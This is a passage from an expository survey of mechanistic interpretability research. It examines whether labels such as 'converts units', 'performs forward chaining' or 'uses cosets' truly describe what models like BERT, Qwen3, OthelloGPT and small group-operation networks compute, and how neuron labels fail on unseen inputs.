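The contrast between 2% and 76% exaggerates the case against conversion. A linear formula changes gradually with the margin, so it can't jump at zero from a strong preference for the second to a strong preference for the first. On close pairs, it would therefore poorly predict even a model that always gave the right answer with full confidence. When Sasaki and colleagues replaced the linear formulas with small neural networks, which can represent such a jump, the true margin explained 36% of the variation on close pairs, compared with 74% for the exact number and unit differences.

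That smaller gap is the better evidence. If the model's preference depended only on the two converted lengths, knowing the numbers and units separately would add nothing, but it doubles the share explained. However, the preference score mixes choice with confidence, so a model that converted units but was less confident when they differed would also produce a gap. The task also allows both lengths to have the same unit, and for 110 cm and 120 cm, "pick the larger number" is correct. The published scores do not separate such pairs from pairs with different units. A direct check would compare accuracy on 110 cm and 120 cm with accuracy on 110 cm and 1.2 m. The lengths are the same, so a model that converts accurately should do equally well on both.

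Cruder cues do not explain the preferences. Formulas that combined the units with the first digit or the number of digits explained at most 19% of the variation on close pairs.

### Swapping the number and unit differences

Sasaki and colleagues then used distributed alignment search to run interchange interventions. Each one took the number difference from one question and the unit difference from another. For example, the number difference in "500 cm or 2 m" is 2.4, and the unit difference in "3 mm or 4 m" is −3. They add up to −0.6, so after the swap the model should choose the second quantity. Qwen3-4B-Base gave the predicted answer in 89% of such swaps, averaged over three layers. When the group looked for the two converted lengths instead, the figure was 81%. Swaps with random rotations did no better than chance, which was 50%.

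The model's activity fits "compares numbers and units separately" better than "converts, then compares", although 81% is also well above chance. But the better-fitting candidate adds the exact differences, which gives the right answer for every pair, so it is a second algorithm rather than a set of rough cues. None of the candidates in this experiment used only the direction of each difference, so the swap results are compatible with both an exact sum and a heuristic ensemble. Only the fitted formulas provide evidence that the cues are rough, and the group acknowledges that its methods do not rule out exact computation.

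The textbook description can be easier to justify for a model that writes out its working. When comparing 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 converted the first length to 45.97 mm and correctly chose the second as longer. For 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted the units, but remarked that 0.047 mm is a tiny fraction of a millimetre and that the other length is "way larger".

### SimpleLogic

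The best-known example of the same problem in logic comes from *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether BERT could learn to draw conclusions from facts and rules. The problems, called SimpleLogic, contain facts such as "Alice is happy", rules such as "if happy, then kind", and a query such as "is Alice sad?". They don't use the adjectives' ordinary meanings, so general knowledge doesn't help.

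A short algorithm called forward chaining solves all of these problems. It starts from the facts, applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose the only fact is "happy" and the rules are "if happy, then kind" and "if kind and tired, then sad". One step proves "kind". The second rule also needs "tired", which nothing proves, so the answer to "sad?" is False. SimpleLogic problems need up to six steps.

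Zhang and colleagues proved that BERT is large enough to run this algorithm. They set the network's parameters by hand so that the first layer reads the text and each later layer carries out one step, with the last layer also reporting the answer. A BERT with n layers can then solve every problem that needs at most n − 2 steps. They built the standard 12-layer version, and it solved every problem that needs up to ten steps.

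They then trained BERT in the usual way, on examples drawn by two methods. "Rules first" picks facts and rules at random and works out which statements follow. "Answers first" decides at random which statements are true and then picks rules that agree with this. Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce different problems with different frequency. Accuracy depended on the number of steps a problem needed:

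| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 96.0% | 90.4% | 75.0% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 59.5% | 65.6% | 69.2% |

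Forward chaining gives the same answer to a problem whichever method generated it, so the second and last rows refute the label "performs forward chaining", even though the first and third rows alone could reasonably have suggested it. The second row is still compatible with a weaker label, since BERT might chain correctly for two or three steps and then fall back on cues. The last row rules out even the weaker label for its model, which already fails on problems that need a single step. A model trained on both kinds of problem scored at least 95.6% on new problems of both kinds, but only 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of the answers-first method.

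One cue is the number of rules. Adding rules can only make more statements provable, so the answer is True more often in problems with more rules. In the rules-first data, the answer was True for half of the problems with 38 rules and for 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues made a training set in which the number of rules no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. A model trained on it got 68.1% of the six-step answers-first problems right, up from 57.3%.

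This shows that BERT used the cue, but the cue explains only about 11 points of a 38-point drop. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to other statistical patterns and argue that nobody could remove them all, because cues predict the answer much better in combination. In the rules-first data, the answer was True for 91% of problems with 15 facts, 97.5% of those that also had a certain average rule length, and 99% of those that had exactly 58 rules as well. To balance the answers for that last combination alone, they would have had to generate at least 56 times as many problems. They did not look inside BERT, so it remains unknown which cues it combined and how.

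### Later results on learning logic

*Reasoning in Transformers* (2024) replicated BERT's failure and found that a model trained to write out proofs still did worse on unfamiliar problems if the number of rules had predicted the answer in its training data. *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models* (2023) reports that training on SimpleLogic did not improve a model's performance on other sets of logic problems.

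Other training methods have produced networks that can fairly be described as running an algorithm, within limits. *Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (2024) describes models that learned to write out their steps on satisfiability problems, which ask whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The models were nearly always right on formulas generated in ways not used in training, provided the number of variables stayed within the training range. One test set used pairs of formulas that differ in a single token out of at least 96 but have opposite answers. Counting cues like BERT's are almost useless on such pairs, so this test is much harder to pass with a heuristic ensemble than another sample of ordinary problems.

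*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small transformer to follow chains of links. The training problems needed at most four steps, but the model then solved every test problem, including ones that needed up to eleven, by following the chain one link at a time. As the title indicates, this result depended on the training data. BERT's failure therefore reflected what it learned from certain data while answering in a single pass. The hand-built version had already ruled out the architecture as the cause.

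### How current models carry truth values to the answer

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied the internal workings of four newer models in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*: two sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The answer is True, because B is false. The problems cover 11 kinds of logical rule, and about half need a second step. The models had to answer immediately.

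The group proposes four connected mechanisms. First, processing is divided into stages, with the facts mattering mostly in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the query in late ones. Second, information within each part of the prompt collects at the final token, such as "True" in "A is True". The third mechanism is a lookup, in which influence shifts in the middle layers from that word to the places where the expression mentions A, as if the model were filling in A's value. On harder problems, the original word stays influential into the late layers. Fourth, some attention heads seem to specialise in marking boundaries, moving information within a part, or fetching truth values.

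Patching and ablation support much of this for Qwen3. The order of the stages stayed the same when Chen and colleagues put the expression before the facts, so it doesn't just reflect the layout of the prompt. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 of the heads that fetch truth values reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, whereas ablating 64 heads from outside the three groups widened it by 0.04. This control is weak, because they had shortlisted the heads by how much damage their removal did. The roles were much less distinct in the other models. Llama's accuracy fell to about 55% whichever group they removed, and Mistral's performance dropped even when they removed heads from outside the groups.

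These experiments trace how truth values move through the model, but any method of answering would have to move them. Consider a two-step problem in which A is True, B is False, C is "A and B", D is True, and the query is "C or D". The answer is True, and changing D to False makes it False. A model that ignored A, B and C and repeated the value of D would get both versions right. This shortcut works for every such pair in which changing D changes the answer, because D affects "C or D" only when C is False and "C and D" only when C is True, and in both cases the answer equals D. A model that relied on it would also fetch a truth value and carry it to the end of the prompt, as the proposed mechanism describes.

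Chen and colleagues analysed only pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers where the model got both right. This excludes a model that outputs True regardless of the facts. But it also discards the problems on which a cue such as "repeat D" gives the wrong answer, which are the ones that could reveal that a model relies on the cue. For Llama and Mistral, only 38% and 35% of pairs passed when the facts came first. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right, so many of the pairs that passed may have been correct by chance.

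If the values and the choice between "and" and "or" are random, a model that always repeats D will be right 75% of the time. In the group's tests with the facts first, Qwen3-8B got 88% of two-step problems right and Qwen3-14B got 83%, so they must use more than this cue. With the expression first, they got only 70% and 62%.

The two Qwen models also had trouble with contradictions. On problems built around "A and ¬A", which is always false, they scored between 48% and 64%, but Qwen3-14B scored 100% on problems built around expressions like "¬A or ¬B". A procedure that looks up each value and applies "not", "and" and "or" in turn should be no less accurate on the contradictions.

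The tests therefore don't exclude cue-based answers. They support the label "looks up truth values and passes them on in stages", mainly for Qwen3, but not "deduces the answer by applying the rules of logic". Chen and colleagues say they don't know what the MLPs compute, and "and" and "or" could obviously be computed there. An interchange intervention on C would test the stronger label. One could copy C's value from a problem where it is True into one where it is False, with D chosen so that C decides the answer, and check whether the answer changes.

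### Legal moves in Othello

Board games have equally clear rules. In Othello, a move is legal if it traps a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's pieces. The trapped pieces then change colour. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained only on lists of moves from random legal games to predict which moves are legal next. Its top prediction is illegal about once in 10,000 moves.

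A person would find the legal moves in Othello by updating a board after each move and then checking every line. OthelloGPT has something like a board. Linear probes on its activations can classify each square as blank, "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours". When researchers edit the activations so that the probes decode a different board, the predicted moves change to match. But a network with eight layers can't update a board sixty times in sequence, so it must compute the position another way.

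*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, proposes that the model relies on many independent local rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. The rule ignores the colour of the pieces on B4 and C4, so it sometimes marks them wrongly, and later layers correct the mistake. The researchers also found "clock neurons" that respond mainly to the number of moves played. These could help because moves to corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game.

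The report has more systematic evidence about how the network chooses legal moves. In total, 1,036 patterns of pieces make some move legal. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detect, almost perfectly, one or more of the patterns for a single move. Such neurons in layers 4 to 6 cover about 75% of the patterns. Removing one typically lowers the probability of its move, but only by 1.5% on average.

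The name "bag of heuristics" fits the first half of this account better than the second. The rule about A4 is a rough guess that can be wrong. But a neuron that detects a legal pattern is right nearly every time it fires, and a complete set of such neurons would amount to the rules of Othello, written out square by square. A commenter on the LessWrong report similarly argues that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would look like a mass of unrelated local checks if a computer ran all its steps in parallel. The researchers say they cannot rule out that OthelloGPT also learns a single succinct algorithm.

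The evidence on how the network works out the colours is thin, and one later test went against the account. The case for local rules rests largely on the A4 example, and the researchers' note on it, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, only hypothesises that the network uses many similar rules. In 2025, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* looked for neurons that follow rules of the form "flip this many pieces in this direction". The author found plausible candidates and then, for each move, ablated every neuron except those whose rules applied. If the labels were right, the network should still have flipped the correct pieces. In most layers, it did no better than with all the neurons ablated. The author calls this only mild evidence against the heuristics account, because the test covered one family of rules and the code might have contained a bug.

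The pattern neurons did better when tested. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted each neuron with a decision tree of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The group then ablated the neurons that, according to their trees, detect one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The trees therefore predict where ablation has more effect. But the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two-thirds of the positions with the ablated pattern, and the group concludes that other mechanisms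 also contribute.

Even the claim that a model "keeps track of the board" depends on the test. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the layout of the board. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello models rely on the board when they learn something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues gave every board position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model further on a few examples, and looked at how it labelled the rest. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position, and should treat different positions as different. The models tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, so two different boards with the same legal moves often got the same label.

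Both findings can be true of the same network. It may compute a board on the way to its answer, but the list of legal moves, which is all its training rewarded, transfers most readily to a new task. Someone who read "has a model of the board" as a claim about how the network would generalise would have predicted these labels wrongly.

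## Networks that fit more than one explanation

A wrong label for part of a language model can go unnoticed because nobody has tried the inputs that would expose it. With a small network that has only 14,400 possible inputs, a computer can check them all in about two seconds. Yet two research groups studied the same kind of small network and described different algorithms, much as happened with the Clock and the Pizza. A third group then found gaps in both descriptions.

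### Permutations and cosets

The networks learned to combine permutations, which are ways of rearranging a row of objects. With three cards in the order ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BAC and then BCA. These two swaps combine into a single permutation that moves the first card to the end. The order of the swaps matters, because swapping the last two cards first gives ACB and then CAB.

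Three cards have six permutations. They form a group, which means that combining any two gives one of the six, one of them changes nothing, and each can be undone by one of the six. The hours on a clock face also form a group when combined by addition.

Two of the six permutations leave the third card where it is and form a smaller group, or subgroup. Two others move the third card to the middle, and the last two move it to the front. These three pairs are cosets of the subgroup. Sorting the six permutations by which card ends up third gives a different division into cosets.

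Most of the research used five cards, which have 120 permutations and therefore 14,400 ordered pairs. The network receives two permutations and must output the one that results from combining them. Each neuron in its single hidden layer adds two numbers, one for each input, and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

### Matrices or cosets?

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained these networks with representation theory, which describes groups using matrices (square grids of numbers). In this account, the network turns the two inputs into matrices and multiplies them to get the answer's matrix. For each candidate answer, it then multiplies that matrix by the one that undoes the candidate and adds up the numbers on the diagonal, a total called the trace. The trace is highest when the candidate is right, because the matrices then cancel out.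 For addition on a clock face, the matrices are rotations and the trace is twice the Clock's score, so the Clock is a special case.

A group has several such sets of matrices, called representations. The network studied most closely used two. One records only whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other, the "standard" representation, uses four-by-four matrices, and the trace of each matrix is the number of cards that the permutation leaves in place, minus one.

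The evidence resembled that for the Clock. The traces from these two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and using them in place of the logits cut the network's loss by 70%. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard matrix of the answer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the representation that records whether a permutation is odd or even. They describe neurons that each test one fact about the answer, such as whether the card in position 1 ends up in position 5. The card ends up there only if the first permutation moves it to some position and the second moves the card in that position to position 5.

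In one example, a neuron assigns the five positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. Suppose the first permutation moves the first card to position 2, which contributes −2. If the second permutation moves the card in position 2 to position 5, it contributes +2 and the sum is zero. If it instead moves the card in position 1 to position 5, it contributes +4. The sum is then +2 and the neuron fires, which shows that the first card has not reached position 5. A partner neuron with the signs reversed covers the negative sums. The network then raises the logits of all the permutations that don't move the first card to position 5. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and together they single out the right answer.

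Permutations that move the first card to the same place form a coset, so a neuron of this kind should respond identically to all of them. Stander and colleagues found that over 99.2% of neurons responded to cosets this way to some degree, most of them almost perfectly. Deleting the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks.

The two accounts sound incompatible, but they can give nearly the same scores. Suppose that each of the 25 tests in the coset account adds one point to every candidate it favours. A candidate's score then depends only on how many cards it puts in the right place:

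| Cards in the right place | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace of the standard matrix | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Points from the coset tests | 20 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 |

The rows differ by a constant, which does not affect the probabilities. The good fit between traces and logits is therefore no evidence that the network uses matrices rather than cosets. Stander and colleagues make this objection more generally.

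Chughtai and colleagues also extracted the matrix of the answer almost exactly from the hidden neurons, but this doesn't show which explanation is right either. The logits are weighted sums of the neurons' activations, so if the logits match the traces, the matrix must be recoverable from the neurons, however the network arrived at the answer. For the same reason, the helix for a + b in GPT-J doesn't show that the model uses the Clock algorithm.

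### One account that includes both

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, point out that the matrix account does not explain how neurons that only add inputs and set negative results to zero could multiply matrices. Under the coset account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the card reaches the right place, but many sets of values would satisfy this. A set that also made the inputs nearly cancel in other cases would cause mistakes, and the account does not explain why the trained network avoids such sets.

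Their account is easiest to picture with four cards, each assigned to a corner of a tetrahedron. Every permutation of the cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection that moves the corners onto one another. A matrix describes each movement, and a coset contains all the movements that take one particular corner to the same place. Projecting the corners onto a line gives each a number, like the 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the example above. With five cards, the standard representation works the same way, with five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Each neuron handles one pair of points, so a complete set needs at least 25 neurons.

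This explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. They trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting values, and the networks learned different representations. The standard representation appeared much more often than another that also uses four-by-four matrices. Wu and colleagues calculated that the rarer one needs at least ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

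### Accuracy guarantees as a test

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues asked how high an accuracy each one could guarantee without running the network on every input. The test has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly, with weights as close as possible to those of the real one.
2. Calculate the smallest margin by which the right answer can beat every wrong answer in the idealised network.
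3. Calculate the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones, in the direction that would hurt the right answer.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them, so their share is a guaranteed minimum accuracy.

For example, if the margin is 10 and the difference is at most 3, the real network can't get that input wrong. If the difference could be as large as 12, the network may still be right, but the explanation doesn't prove it.

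A good explanation saves work in the second step. In the unified account, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 inputs and a single run of the idealised network is enough to find it. These were the averages for 100 networks trained on five cards:

| Method | Guaranteed accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
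| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| Unified account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4% because it was close to 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks actually departed from the account. In some, different neurons projected the points onto different lines, and others lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

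A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, because it limits how much the real weights can differ from the idealised ones. A guarantee of zero is much less informative. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic when they turned the coset account into a calculation. They also found that every network they examined had the regularities that both earlier groups reported. The coset account therefore looks incomplete rather than false.

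The test also requires explanations to be precise. A list of heuristic labels for Llama 3 would fail at the first step, because a label such as "fires when the answer ends in 8" doesn't specify how strongly the neuron fires or how much it adds to each logit.

### Interventions that could not tell the difference

Stander and colleagues had already tested the coset account by altering their networks and checking whether performance changed as expected. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except itself and the one containing only zero, so it has no useful cosets. The accuracies were nevertheless similar:

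| Change to the network | Permutations | Addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's weights | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Let neurons output the size of negative sums instead of zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The last change also reduced the loss in both kinds of network. Stander and colleagues had called this a "very strange property" that the matrix account does not predict, but it has a simple explanation that doesn't involve cosets. A neuron's normal output is half the sum plus half its absolute value, and the half-sums cancel across neurons. The change therefore doubles the remaining part, so a network that is already right assigns a higher probability to the right answer.

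The interventions add little support for the coset account because its rivals predict the same results, although the opposite results could have refuted it. Gavin McCracken's group argues that networks trained on a prime modulus use approximate cosets, which would make the similar results expected. Even then, the interventions would not test the specific claim about exact subgroups.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

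In the permutation example, a third explanation could incorporate the other two. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues investigated whether the standard tests would single out one explanation even if researchers could try every possible one. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

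A search through every possible circuit found 85 that gave the right answer on their own. Each circuit's neurons could be labeled as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", in an average of 536 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activations, for a total of 45,543 labelings.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network with interchange interventions. They tried two:

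- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Two algorithms that compute XOR each matched the same network with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways. Testing new inputs can't help choose between the algorithms, because they always give the same answer.

The totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, since they count the same algorithm separately when it appears in different neurons. But every network had more than one labelled circuit, and the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, even though the search left out the largest circuits. Training a network on several logic tasks at once, up to about four, reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had fewer spare neurons.

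These networks are far smaller than a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not carry over to larger networks. Their only check at a larger scale used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

Redundancy is one reason for such numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example, in which a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly, and so does a circuit with only B. They are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. Interventions can rule out both. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B still outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out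 the circuit with only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both neurons.

As with the carry and the tens digit, the solution is to find a case where the explanations predict different results. That was easy here because the two neurons were known from the start. In a large model, where several heuristics may support the same answer, researchers don't know in advance which combinations to change.

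### Explanations of random networks

The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for chance matches.

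The paper collects similar results for neural networks. Probes, methods that highlight important parts of the input, and searches for a given algorithm have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Geiger and colleagues' tests of distributed alignment search on very wide untrained networks point to the same danger.

The basic remedy is to apply the whole method to randomised copies of the network as well. If k of B copies score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

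p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, none of which match the trained network, p is about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this test to probes that predict from BERT's activations whether a film review is positive. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. Random layers still pass on information about which words are in the review, and a probe can probably learn which of those words are negative. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, did better than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers.

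Comparing a trained model with one that has random weights would also be useful for arithmetic. The digits are in the prompt, so a probe might detect carries even in the random model. Only higher probe accuracy on the trained model would suggest that it had learned to compute carries.

One control randomises a single layer to test whether that layer matters. Another keeps the original word vectors and randomises everything after them to test what the later layers add. A third uses a partly trained version of the network, which can show whether a structure appeared before the ability it supposedly explains. The paper also recommends that researchers state which inputs and interventions their explanation covers, estimate its uncertainty, and report all the explanations that fit instead of picking one.

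It describes the comparison with random networks as "a low bar", which seems right. The matrix and coset accounts would presumably both pass, since an untrained network wouldn't be expected to treat cosets alike. The comparison can show that training produced some structure, but not which algorithm uses it.

### Several mechanisms in one circuit

The usual way to find a circuit in a language model is to score each connection between components on many prompts, average the scores, and keep the connections with the highest averages. This always yields one circuit, even if the model handles different prompts in different ways. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested what happens when the prompts deliberately mix two tasks.

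One task was addition. In the other, the prompt listed which object was in which box, such as a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model had to name the object in one of the boxes. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they kept the top 5% of connections and measured each circuit's faithfulness on new prompts:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
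| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

A negative score means the circuit did worse than a model with every component ablated. The circuits for the separate tasks were nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit did at least as well as both. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit's high scores might look for a single algorithm that adds numbers and tracks boxes.

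A dataset for one task could contain a similar hidden mixture, although nobody would mix these tasks by accident. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the subject matter. They tested whether the circuit found on each variant in a pair also worked on the other, using 136 pairs across three models. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

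The 7 pairs are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A circuit that works in only one direction may contain the other circuit plus some extra parts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first of eight objects had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. None of the 7 pairs came from addition, which the group tested in only one model and with five pairs.

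In a heuristic ensemble, different sums depend on different neurons. A circuit averaged over 100 sums could therefore combine the neurons for many kinds of sum and partly miss those that matter for only a few. The study exposes this weakness in research on heuristic ensembles, but it doesn't show that language models add in several separate ways.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits. Their program groups prompts that depend on similar connections, without knowing which task or variant each belongs to, and then finds a circuit for each group. It separated different tasks completely. It also put the variants in the seven difficult pairs into largely separate groups, and in four of these pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them. Random splits, used as a control, also produced a visible division in two of the seven pairs. For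 the other 129 pairs, sorting was not consistently better than random splitting. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

### When any of several explanations will do

Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions, and nobody has to choose between them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it, even if other explanations also fit. Defenders of distributed alignment search have used this argument against the charge that its results can be illusory.

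The reply works for someone who wants to predict only the XOR network's outputs, since both algorithms always predict them correctly. It works less well when explanations agree only on the inputs that researchers examined. The school method for comparing numbers and the invented ensemble of digit rules agree on numbers up to 999 but give different answers when comparing 2,100 with 1,900. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that tests of usefulness also need controls, because a random network may do just as well on them.

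Controlling a network also requires a more complete explanation than predicting its outputs does. In the network with two copies of its input, the circuit with only A correctly predicts every output. But if someone relied on that circuit and deleted A to disable the network, the network would still work.

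## Neuron labels tested on inputs the labeller did not see

Labels for single neurons are especially likely to fit only the inputs that researchers examined, because the labels are usually based on very few inputs. The standard method is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. The labeller may see only ten examples, all of which strongly activate the neuron, and never sees inputs that fit the same description but leave the neuron inactive.

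### Ten examples and the label "subtraction"

Suppose a neuron, like the one in layer 24 of Llama 3 8B, fires whenever the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180. Its top ten examples might include "226 − 68", "401 − 236" and "950 − 785". All ten are subtractions, so "subtraction" is an accurate and natural label for them. A labeller who only looked for a shared topic would not notice that the answers fall in a narrow range, though one who worked them out might.

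Two fractions measure how well a label fits:

precision = inputs that fit the label and excite the neuron / inputs that fit the label

recall = inputs that fit the label and excite the neuron / inputs that excite the neuron

With operands from 0 to 999 and no negative results, there are 500,500 possible subtractions, and the neuron fires on 25,885 of them. The label "subtraction" has 100% recall, because every input that excites the neuron is a subtraction, but its precision is 5.2%. Someone who predicted from the label that the neuron would fire on a new subtraction would be wrong about 19 times out of 20.

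The F1 score combines the two fractions as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. For this neuron, four possible labels would score as follows:

| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Result from 100 to 199 | 30% | 100% | 47% |
| Result from 150 to 180 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Result of exactly 165 | 100% | 3% | 6% |

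The last label could come from the same procedure. If the neuron is most active in the middle of its range, the top ten examples might all have the result 165.

Showing that the label "subtraction" is too broad requires inputs chosen because they fit the label, whether or not the neuron fires on them. Ten random subtractions would probably be enough. Looking at more of the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly would not help, because they would all be subtractions.

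### One BERT neuron with three meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a label based on a neuron's top examples can change completely when the examples come from a different collection of texts. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each that activated a given neuron in the last layer most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date. Those from a collection of novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

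Each set of ten sentences then went to two human annotators, who looked for patterns without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. A labeller with one collection would have found a clear pattern and had no reason to suspect the others.

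Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions, which are arbitrary weighted mixtures of neurons. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of those sets, so a clear pattern among the top examples is weak evidence that a neuron detects anything in particular. The researchers attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, which means the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the topic shared by its outermost sentences differs from one collection to another. Some of the patterns may have come from the annotators, one of whom found 40 patterns in 25 sets while another found 23 in 40.

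Despite the illusion, some of BERT's neurons do have a stable meaning, in that the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily with their activation in all four collections. Top examples are a poor way to find such relationships, because a sentence usually has several properties, and its neighbours may share one that is unrelated to the neuron's activation.

### GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL

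Two years later, *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) automated the labelling and the testing at OpenAI. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes the steps. GPT-4 read five 64-token excerpts that strongly excited a neuron, with the activation at each token converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, and wrote a label. Given the label but not the activations, it then predicted the activation at every token in other excerpts on the same scale. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, which is 1 for a perfect linear match and 0 for none.

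In scoring by simulation, a language model, called the simulator, has to predict a neuron's behaviour from its label. The group scored labels for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL this way. Few labels scored well. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* reports that about 1,000 scored at least 0.8, while Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) count about 1,700 in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

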